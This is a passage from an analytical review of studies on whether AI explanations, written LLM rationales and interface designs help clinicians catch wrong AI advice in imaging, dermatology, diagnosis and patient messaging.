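The experiment is also a poor test of error detection, because the AI was much more accurate than the clinicians. Its average error was 9.4 days, while the clinicians had to estimate age by eye instead of taking measurements, as sonographers normally do. Anything that moved them towards the AI's estimates would tend to improve their average accuracy. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also counted reliance as appropriate if a clinician followed the AI when its estimate was closer to the truth than her own, or held back when it was further away. Appropriate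 reliance was 65.8% without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians' confidence showed a small but statistically significant rise with explanations.

In a breast ultrasound study, clinicians were less accurate when the AI marked the suspected tumour. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify images as healthy, benign or malignant. They saw ten images without AI and then ten at each of four levels of explanation. With the AI's classification alone, they were right about 74% of the time. Adding a probability for each diagnosis made no difference. When the AI also marked the suspected tumour, accuracy fell to about 66%, and it was about 67% when the marking distinguished areas of high and low confidence. Clinicians also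 took longer with this last display and found it harder to understand than the classification alone.

The study's design makes it hard to attribute the seven-point drop to the tumour markings. Every clinician went through the levels in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed, and each level used a different set of ten images. When the markings first appeared, clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as before but were right less often. This would be expected if the AI, which was 81% accurate overall, happened to make more mistakes on those images. The result is a reason to test tumour markings properly before relying on them, but it only weakly supports the researchers' view that the simplest design was best.

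The group's other paper, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, appears to analyse the same experiment, since the number of clinicians, their average age and the five conditions are identical. High confidence scores increased trust but also over-reliance, which lowered accuracy. Low scores made clinicians slower and less inclined to agree. A confidence score can therefore make clinicians more cautious about wrong advice when the score is low, but less cautious when it is high.

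### The evidence in favour

Some results are more favourable, and one large study suggests that the type of explanation matters. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians simulated AI advice on chest X-rays. Some saw a local explanation, which marked the relevant part of the X-ray, and others saw a global one, which compared the X-ray with examples of the diagnosis. When the advice was correct, physicians with local explanations were right more often (about 93% of the time, compared with 85%) and spent less time considering the advice than those with global ones. This helps busy clinicians, because most advice from a good tool is correct and confirming it quickly saves time.

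When the AI's advice was wrong, physicians' accuracy was about 24% with local explanations, which marked the image, and 26% with global ones. Local explanations did not visibly help physicians reject bad advice, and physicians who saw them aligned with the AI more quickly whether or not it was right. The experiment compared the two kinds of explanation only with each other, so it cannot show whether either was better than no explanation.

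Before the eye-tracking experiment, Chanda's group tested the same kind of explanation with 116 dermatologists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024). The AI's diagnosis alone raised their accuracy from about 66% to 72%. Adding the explanations brought it to about 73%, which was not a significant further change, but the dermatologists became significantly more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more.

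Greater confidence has some value. A dermatologist who is sure that a mole is harmless may spare the patient a biopsy, and one who distrusts a good tool gains nothing from it. But if confidence rises without accuracy, doctors also become surer of their wrong diagnoses, and a confident doctor is less likely to ask a colleague. The result supports using explanations to encourage clinicians to use a tool, which is different from helping them catch its errors.

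Experience in the task may affect who benefits from explanations. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study by Gaube's team in which explanations helped non-experts read X-rays but did not significantly help experts. They also cite research on choosing antidepressants, in which explanations of incorrect predictions made clinicians' decisions worse. These findings are compatible if less experienced clinicians learn more from good explanations and have less knowledge to weigh against bad ones.

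In other studies, clinicians did better with AI but the explanation made little difference. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI and 88.5% with the AI and a heat map, but the gain from adding the heat map was not significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared three kinds of supporting information among 121 participants, with each group seeing the AI's performance characteristics, the contribution of each factor, or example cases. All three groups identified 60% to 62% of the infected patients, compared with 10% with a standard clinical rule. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a plain statement of how well a tool performs may help the user as much as an account of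 its reasoning, and it's quicker to read.

### Whether the clinician can verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a general reason for these disappointing results. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Their standard for success is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

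If an AI claims that a maze has a way out through the left-hand exit and its explanation traces the route, anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is much easier than finding the route. Most medical AI explanations don't allow this kind of check. They describe how the model reached its answer, but that doesn't show whether the answer is right, since a model can be right for bad reasons or wrong despite good ones.

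In the preprint's glaucoma scorecard example, a patient starts with 470 points and loses 9, 55, 19, 28 and 17 for various measurements, leaving 342. Any score below 395 means an urgent referral. An optometrist can check every step of that sum in a few seconds, but she learns almost nothing about whether the answer is right, because she still cannot tell whether this patient will need surgery within three months.

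The argument also fits the factor list, which pointed optometrists to measurements already on the screen. It partly fits the marked tumours too. A radiologist can confirm that there is a lump where the software drew its outline, but the outline does not show whether the lump is benign or malignant. In Prinster's study, a mark on the X-ray let physicians confirm a visible abnormality, which may be why the mark helped when the advice was correct.

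The results for wrong advice in the same study are harder to reconcile with Fok and Weld's argument. A mark that lets a physician verify that an abnormality is present should also let her see that one is absent, but local explanations did not help physicians reject errors. Chanda's explanations also fit the argument poorly, since they named features that a dermatologist could look for in the photograph, but accuracy hardly changed. Han's chest X-ray experiment told people what to inspect and where, which increased their checking but made only a small difference to how often they rejected wrong advice. Being able to verify an answer is evidently not enough, because the clinician also has to do the checking and be good enough at the task to recognise what she sees.

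An explanation seems able to help even when a doctor can't use it to verify the advice. Suppose she sees that a pneumonia prediction rests on the patient's collarbones. She still doesn't know whether he has pneumonia, but she has learned that the advice is worthless and can go back to her own judgement. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had this opportunity and mostly did not take it, but that may be because they were unfamiliar with heat maps, which might still help someone trained to read them.

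The reasoning also becomes circular if researchers call an explanation verifiable only after it has worked. They could avoid this by giving experts the explanations and plenty of time before the main experiment, and measuring how often they can tell right advice from wrong. An explanation that fails this test is unlikely to help on a busy ward, and even one that passes might not help there if checking it takes as long as making the diagnosis from scratch.

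Predictions about the future, which include most risk scores, are the hardest to verify. The bar chart on the ward doctor's phone can help her catch a mistyped breathing rate, but she can't use it to confirm that the man with pneumonia will get worse in the next few hours, and she would learn more by examining him.

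## Whether written explanations help or persuade

A language model could replace the bar chart on the ward doctor's phone with two sentences like those a colleague might use when handing over the patient: "His breathing rate has risen since this morning and he needs more oxygen. His pneumonia is probably getting worse." With a bar chart or heat map, the doctor has to work out what a long bar or a red patch means for the patient. The sentences state the conclusion, so she can understand them faster, but she may also accept it without asking whether the readings support it.

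Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, distinguish three qualities of an explanation. It is correct if its statements about the patient are true, plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Fluent text tends to be plausible whether or not it is correct or faithful. Kayser's team built software that read chest X-rays by first choosing a finding, such as pneumonia, and then writing a sentence to support it in the style of a radiologist's report, even when the finding was wrong.

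A chat tool's written reasons can look like the way it reached its answer even when they are not. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 to diagnose patients and explain each diagnosis step by step. In their published example, GPT-4 gives the diagnosis in the first sentence and the reasons after it. GPT-4 produces text one piece at a time, so reasons it writes after a diagnosis cannot have led to that diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues also acknowledge research in which models' explanations did not match how they had reached their decisions.

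Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. The closest evidence comes from experiments comparing written reasons with other kinds of explanation.

### Skin conditions: the public and physicians

The largest of these studies is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a 2025 preprint by Xu, Hu and colleagues. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* dates the final version, in *Nature Medicine*, to August 2026. In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. In the other, 153 primary care physicians looked at photographs of various skin diseases and typed in their three most likely diagnoses.

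All participants saw 12 photographs, each with an AI's prediction and confidence score. Some saw only these, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation. A neural network made the predictions, but GPT-4V, a separate language model that can process images, wrote the explanations.

For members of the public, the AI was always right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Without AI, these participants were right 69.7% of the time. The table shows the change in their accuracy with AI, in percentage points.

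| Shown with the AI's prediction | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations produced the largest gain when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. The extra loss, compared with showing only the prediction and score, was statistically significant (p = 0.035). Written explanations were still best overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. On these figures, they would remain better than the bare prediction until the AI was wrong about 42% of the time. But that calculation treats all mistakes as equal, and missing a melanoma is far worse than sending someone with a harmless mole to a doctor.

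One of GPT-4V's misleading explanations was for an irregular but harmless mole that the AI had labelled a melanoma. It included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half", a recognised warning sign of melanoma. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely cited signs that were absent but often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. Someone who compared such a sentence with the photograph might well agree with it and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

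When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by no more than about two percentage points in any format. Across all cases, the AI raised the share of correct first diagnoses from 11.5% to about 33%, which implies a gain of roughly 27 points when it was right. Physicians who saw only the prediction and confidence score improved by about 26 points overall, and those with written explanations improved by about 18. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

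In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article by Zewe, Xu explains the contrast between clinicians and lay people by how each group uses the text. Xu says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her training, "so a bad explanation gets caught", while a lay person uses the same text to form an initial opinion.

This account is believable in general, but it fits these physicians poorly. Their first diagnosis was wrong almost nine times in ten, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong predictions, or roughly 380 across the group. If they did as well on those photographs as on the rest, they would have diagnosed only 44 correctly on their own, or 11 for each format. Even if written explanations had overturned half of those 11 correct answers, the researchers would have struggled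 to detect it.

Accuracy also stays the same when a physician replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one. The public had only two answers to choose from, so anyone who accepted a wrong prediction got the case wrong. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from their different tasks.

The researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of the task, and found the students more deferential than the physicians. People counted as deferential if they got cases right only when the AI was right. But a physician who is right 11.5% of the time and sees 2.5 wrong predictions would get all of those cases wrong about 74% of the time even if she ignored the AI. The measure therefore partly counts weak dermatology skills as deference, so the comparison with students is only modest support for the idea that expertise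 protects people.

When the AI was right, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first in only about 38% of cases, by the same rough calculation. They included the correct diagnosis among their three in about 60% of all cases, so many of them seem to have listed the AI's suggestion below their own. General caution about AI would explain both this result and their apparent resistance to its errors.

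The one clear benefit of written explanations for physicians was that their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI, and the benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. A doctor who can tell when she might be wrong is more likely to ask a dermatologist. For the public, written explanations of wrong predictions made confidence a worse guide to accuracy.

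### Text beside chest X-rays

Kayser and colleagues had already found a problem with written explanations in a study of 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant assessed 80 X-rays, 20 with the AI's advice alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The AI was right about 70% of the X-rays. Participants believed they were using four different AI models, although the same one made every prediction.

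When the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. Text did the most harm when radiologists had rated it as relatively accurate. Participants were then about 10% more likely to agree with wrong advice than when they saw no explanation. For example, a sentence might correctly describe hazy patches in both lungs but attribute them to bleeding when the cause is fluid. A doctor who checks the description will find the patches, and may then believe the diagnosis of bleeding.

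Averaged over all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Text also made people less likely to reject correct advice that came with a poor explanation, which offset the harm. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text, compared with 63.8% in the other conditions. In the glaucoma study, the optometrists who saw factor lists also accepted more advice of every kind.

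When good explanations accompanied right advice and poor ones accompanied wrong advice, participants shown both text and a heat map were 6.3 points more accurate than those shown no explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than those shown text alone. A doctor may find it easier to notice a fault when the text mentions the left lung and the heat map highlights the right. However, no developer can guarantee that explanations will be poor whenever the advice is wrong. When the quality of the explanations did not match the correctness of the advice in this way, participants tended to be 3.9 points less accurate with the combination than with no explanation (p = 0.06).

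Participants took 36.0 seconds per X-ray with the advice alone, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both text and a heat map. On average, they ranked text as the best format and heat maps as the worst. They judged the heat-map model to be 17% less accurate than the text model, although the two were identical. A hospital that asked its staff which format they wanted would probably choose text, the format that did worst when the AI was wrong.

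### Lists and step-by-step reasoning

How a written explanation is worded may matter as much as whether one is given. Spitzer's team recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' experience and gave them 20 real cases apiece, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as a short answer with little or no reasoning, as a list of five possible diagnoses with comments on each, or as one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

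| Result | Short answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy (first diagnosis) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working without AI (percentage points) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Wrong diagnoses followed when the explanation was also wrong | 31% | 80% | 30% |
| Average length in words | 63 | 209 | 189 |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The third row of the table does not support this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the short answer. They followed right diagnoses somewhat more often with the reasoning, mainly when the explanation contained mistakes (94% versus 81%).

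Better advice may account for much of the rest. The step-by-step prompt led GPT-4 to solve one more case in 20 than the standard prompt, which could explain up to five of the 7.2 points separating the two groups of radiologists. When the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step advantage was no longer significant. They argue that this excludes the cases where the advice mattered most, and step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness. The experiment is good evidence for choosing a prompt that produces better answers, but much weaker evidence that reading the reasoning helps a radiologist catch a wrong answer.

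The result for lists is surprising, because doctors learn to list alternative diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too soon. In the example case, a 59-year-old woman who has been blind in one eye for years has a mass behind it and tumours in her liver. The correct diagnosis is melanoma of the eye. GPT-4 lists carcinoma, lymphoma, an inflammatory disease, sarcoma and sarcoidosis, with sensible comments on each, but omits melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options make a list look complete, so doctors stop looking beyond it.

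The 80% needs some caution because GPT-4 got seven cases wrong in list form and only four with step-by-step reasoning. The seven may have been harder cases. But in three of them, the correct diagnosis was further down the list, where radiologists could have picked it out.

Length is a practical objection to both longer formats. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the step-by-step explanation takes 47 seconds to read and the short answer 16. The radiologists could take that time, but the ward doctor would use up most of her minute, and the clinicians whom Rahdari's team watched would probably have skimmed to the diagnosis.

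### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

A trial in Pakistan, led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, tested whether physicians who have learned about the weaknesses of language models can resist bad advice from one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

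Physicians who received flawed recommendations in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the control group. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the physicians given flawed recommendations averaged about 62% on the other three, 23 points below the control group.

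Their first-choice diagnoses also scored lower, at 76.1% against 90.5%. These are average scores, not the share of cases physicians got right. According to the trial's registry entry on MedPath, the best diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative nine and a wrong one none.

The gap between the groups combines harm from wrong advice with help from correct advice, as in Dratsch's mammogram experiment. If physicians working without ChatGPT would have scored 75% on the three altered cases, good advice added ten points for the controls and bad advice took 13 from the other group. If they would have scored 62%, the planted errors did no harm and the whole gap came from good advice helping the controls. A third group working without ChatGPT would have shown which scenario is closer to the truth.

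Other trials give a rough idea of how much of the gap is harm and how much is lost help. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning. If that were also true in Pakistan, the physicians would have lost little help, and most of the gap would be harm. But *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points to newer work in which physicians may gain more from a language model after AI training, which everyone in Qazi's trial had received. The gap probably includes both harm and lost help.

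The effect on physicians who read the flawed advice was probably larger than the average effect, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT. On the other hand, few hospitals would keep a tool that made serious errors on half its patients. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so it cannot show whether the 20-hour course helped, but the training did not make physicians safe from the errors. The same research group has since tested nudges as a further defence in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026).

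### Draft replies to patients

Doctors face a similar problem when they review text drafted by an AI. Patients send their doctors far more online messages than they used to, and some health systems now use language models to draft the replies. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that these messages increased by 157% during the pandemic. Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks what to take for a sore knee. The draft recommends ibuprofen in a clear and friendly paragraph but doesn't mention the risk of bleeding. The doctor has to notice that the warning is missing, even though everything in the draft reads well.

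Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulation where primary care doctors reviewed drafts, some containing errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, they sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 doctors dealt inadequately with the errors. Those figures suggest the whole group was probably only about 20.

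Together, the two accounts imply that doctors edited roughly a quarter of the flawed drafts and still left the error in. This is a problem for hospitals that want to monitor review, because the amount of editing is a common measure of how clinicians use drafts. A doctor may soften the greeting and shorten the second paragraph without checking the dose. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe, as expected if they had not noticed most of the errors.

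In everyday practice, clinicians discard most AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found from audit logs that 75 professionals at a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found low adoption in other pilots too, and clinicians almost always had to edit the drafts they used. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, described in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026), found that the drafts often lacked clinical context, and Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, said that AI can sound like a doctor without thinking like one.

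When clinicians use few drafts, fewer errors can reach patients, but this doesn't show that clinicians catch the errors in the drafts they do use. They may reject drafts that are obviously off the point and send those that look right, which would leave the errors that are hardest to see. Better drafts could make this worse by leading clinicians to use more of them and check them less carefully. Doctors also make mistakes in replies they write themselves, so a fair test would compare errors in the messages patients receive when doctors have drafts and when they don't.

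### Links to sources

Some medical chat tools cite guidelines or research papers beside their statements. Unlike a written rationale, a citation lets the doctor check the answer against something the model did not write. If a tool advises against gentamicin for a patient with failing kidneys and cites a guideline, the doctor can open the guideline to see whether it contains that advice and whether it applies to patients like hers.

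The link to the guideline protects the clinician only if she opens it. Even unopened, it may make the answer look better supported than it is. Busy clinicians will probably leave many links closed. Participants in Han's chest X-ray experiment left the evidence card closed in most cases with wrong advice, and a card takes much less time to read than a guideline.

Quoting the relevant sentence beside the answer would save the doctor a click, but she would still need the context to know whether the sentence applies to her patient.

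### Why some physicians seemed to resist

Wrong advice seemed not to affect the physicians in Xu's study, whereas Qazi's physicians in Pakistan did worse with it and Spitzer's radiologists often followed it. Differences between the tasks explain part of this. Wrong advice can lower accuracy only when people would otherwise have been right, and Xu's physicians rarely were. They also had a photograph to compare with the text. Qazi's physicians had only a written case, so they had to recognise a false recommendation from memory or look it up.

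Expertise seems to help when researchers compare people on the same task. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation with 20 residents, those with more training had about 90% lower odds of automation bias. The researchers want a larger study to confirm this. The radiologists in Spitzer's experiment had practised for more than a decade on average, but they still followed most of the wrong diagnoses at the top of GPT-4's lists. The trial in Pakistan suggests that knowing about AI's failings can't replace knowing the right answer.

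When physicians see the AI's answer also matters. Half of Xu's physicians gave their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. Among those with written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first, as it often does for ward doctors.

The evidence that wrong advice in fluent text can mislead physicians is stronger than the evidence that they resist it. It is less certain whether the written reason makes them more likely to follow wrong advice. Qazi's trial did not compare recommendations with and without reasons, and Xu's physicians had too few correct answers at the start for wrong advice to change many of them. Kayser's X-ray study comes closest to answering the question, but it included students and excluded radiologists. A better test would recruit physicians who can solve most of the cases unaided, give all of them the same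 wrong advice, and show the written reason to only half.

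## Interface designs that prompt checking

A designer can change what the clinician does before she accepts the advice, even if the explanation does not expose a mistake. One way is cognitive forcing, a step at the moment of decision that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think. Medicine used such steps before AI, in checklists and in "time-outs" for reconsidering a diagnosis. For example, the ward doctor might have to enter how ill she thinks the patient is before the score appears on her phone. Other designs add a warning or examples to the advice, or hide advice that is likely to be wrong.

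| Design | What the clinician sees | Step of the safety argument | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | The case alone, then the advice once she has recorded an answer | Comparing the advice with the patient | No measurable increase in one small experiment |
| Forced wait | The case alone for 30 seconds, then the advice | Comparing | 30 seconds |
| Accuracy rate and traffic light | The tool's past accuracy and a red, orange or green signal | Comparing, and changing the decision | A glance at two cues |
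| Two-factor retrieval | The AI's diagnosis beside four confirmed examples of it | Comparing | Four more images to look at, which nobody has timed |
| Selective display | No advice on doubtful cases | None, because it removes the wrong advice | An unaided judgement on each of those cases |

### Answering before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an early test with members of the public in *To Trust or to Think*. The 199 volunteers picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of them wrong. In some rounds volunteers saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and in others they had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

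When the AI was wrong, volunteers picked the right ingredient 49% of the time without AI, 8% with the suggestion in plain view and 27% with one of the forcing steps. The forcing steps recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy, and the three versions of them did not differ significantly. Across all the meals, volunteers did about as well with forcing (57%) as with the suggestion in plain view (56%). Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, those averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Forcing seems to have made volunteers warier of correct suggestions as well as wrong ones.

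Volunteers also tended to like and trust the designs less when they did better on cases the AI got wrong. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly when the AI was wrong.

Clinicians have professional habits that online volunteers lack. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the timing of AI advice with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each looked for 33 possible findings on 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the X-ray, and eight saw them only after recording their own answers. A red triangle marked every finding for which the AI's confidence was at least 60%.

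The anchoring is visible at the 60% line, where the triangle appears. A finding at 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one at 59%, so a radiologist working from the image should treat them much alike. But the chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points at that line among radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start, and by 11 points among those who answered first. The triangle can explain little of the 11-point jump, because radiologists who answered first almost never changed an answer after seeing it. Its effect on those who saw the results from the start was therefore probably closer to 13 points than 24.

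Clinicians tend to stick with whichever answer comes first, their own or the AI's. Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and when the AI disagreed with them, they kept their own answer about 95% of the time. This protects patients from the AI's bad advice but also deprives them of its good advice. The AI was right on 94% of the findings, compared with 90% for the radiologists if they answered first and 91% if they did not. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, those who answered first did slightly better when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly worse when it was right (94% against 96%). With so few radiologists, chance could explain either difference.

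The extra step did not measurably slow them down. They averaged 191 seconds per X-ray, compared with 189 for the others, but individual averages ranged from about one minute to more than six, so a real delay could go undetected in a group this small. Many also saved time by looking only briefly at the AI's results once they appeared, which is a drawback if those results are useful.

When radiologists reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had answered before seeing its results wanted a colleague's opinion in 9% of cases, compared with 22% for those who saw the results from the start. The numbers are small and varied widely between radiologists, but the difference could matter because second opinions seemed to protect patients in Nagendran's intensive care simulation. A design that adds one safeguard could therefore remove another by making clinicians surer of themselves.

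There is less evidence from doctors treating people. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2023), 50 American physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, answered questions about risk and treatment, and reconsidered their answers after reading GPT-4's advice. They all answered before seeing the advice, so the study could not show whether the order mattered. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised comparison of workflows for diagnosis with AI, which is better suited to that question. Xu's dermatology experiment did vary the order, and physicians with written explanations deferred more to the AI when its answer came first.

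Answering before seeing the AI's output suits a radiologist, who has the image in front of her. A ward doctor can't make a fully independent judgment first, because the alert already shows that the software has flagged the patient as at risk. Her phone could withhold the score until she has examined him, but if she hasn't seen him since morning, a quick guess typed in the corridor would be a weak basis for rejecting the software's assessment.

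### Comparing the patient's image with examples

Two-factor retrieval gives clinicians reference material to check the AI's advice against. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) showed physicians an AI's diagnosis of a chest X-ray next to four other X-rays on which doctors had confirmed that diagnosis. If the AI reported a collapsed lung, the physician could compare the patient's X-ray with four real ones. The team retrieved these examples by diagnosis, so they do not depend on how the model reached its answer, unlike the similar images in Nicolson's ultrasound experiment, which came from the model's own matching.

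Sixty-nine physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 X-rays by choosing from 14 options. The AI was right about two-thirds of the images.

| Shown with the X-ray | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis and optional heat map | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| No AI | 45% | 24% |

Solomon and colleagues describe 70% as the overall accuracy with examples, but that figure covers only the X-rays the AI got right. When the X-rays it got wrong are included, accuracy works out to about 55% with examples and 52% with the diagnosis alone. The examples did not visibly help physicians reject wrong advice, and the effect of the AI's correctness did not vary significantly between formats.

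The team infers that physicians fell back on their own expertise when the AI was wrong, since they did no worse with it than without it. But physicians working alone were right about only 24% of those X-rays, so, like the physicians in Xu's experiment, they had few correct answers that wrong advice could change. More promisingly, physicians who were unsure had an accuracy of about 30% with examples, compared with 15% with the diagnosis alone, although these were subsets of an already small sample.

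One weakness is that all four examples show the diagnosis the AI proposed, so they help a physician see why it might be right. A skin fold can look like the edge of a collapsed lung on an X-ray, and seeing four real collapsed lungs may make the resemblance more convincing. Showing two examples of the diagnosis and two of its common lookalikes would test the advice more fairly but take longer.

### An accuracy rate and a traffic light

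A warning takes less time to read than four X-rays. In their 2026 trial of nudges, Qazi and colleagues gave 72 physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. All the physicians had been trained to use AI, but the group's earlier trial had shown that such training was not enough protection. The nudge combined a line stating how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests with a numerical rating of the recommendation, shown with a red, orange or green light.

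Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence so far that a small change to the display can help physicians working with a faulty language model, but the interval includes benefits too small to matter. If the score averages all six cases and the cues helped only with the three faulty recommendations, the gain on those was about 15 points. The cues may instead have encouraged physicians to use the sound recommendations, and the difference in scores could reflect either effect or both. It is also unclear which cue worked, because physicians saw both or neither.

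According to the registry entry by Qazi and colleagues, three other language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged their ratings to set the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%. Ratings of 90%, 85% and 50% from the three models average 75%, so the physician sees red. If all three models are wrong about a drug in the same way, they might rate a dangerous recommendation at 95%, 95% and 92%. The physician then sees orange, as she would for most correct recommendations.

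The planted errors were probably easy for the light to catch. The researchers had altered the recommendations, and one of the models rating the text had also supplied the original advice, so it could flag a sentence that it would not have written. A language model's own mistakes often come from gaps or errors in its training material, and models trained on similar material may have the same gaps. To find out whether the light works on a ward, researchers would have to test it on errors that the model made by itself and report how many turned red.

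### Calibrated confidence and confident mistakes

The traffic light compares a confidence rating with an accuracy rate, which makes sense only if the ratings are calibrated. Ratings are calibrated when they match how often the answers are right, so about 80 of every 100 answers given with 80% confidence are correct.

Well-calibrated confidence scores show how often answers at each confidence level are wrong, but not which ones. Suppose a well-calibrated tool answers 1,000 questions, 800 with 95% confidence and 200 with 60%. About 40 of the confident answers and 80 of the doubtful ones will be wrong. A warning on the doubtful answers would cover two-thirds of the errors, and about four in ten of the answers it prompted a doctor to check would be wrong, which makes checking worthwhile. The other 40 errors would carry no warning and would be shown with 95% confidence.

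Those 40 confident errors may now be harder to catch than before, since high confidence scores increased over-reliance in Rezaeian's breast ultrasound experiment. If the doctor used to catch 30% of all 120 errors, she caught 36. With the warning, she might catch 60% of the 80 doubtful errors and 5% of the 40 confident ones, for a total of 50. She would catch more errors overall but miss 38 of the confident ones, because she would rarely look for them. A tool can also be well calibrated for patients in general but poorly calibrated for a particular group, such as people on dialysis, if the training data included few of them.

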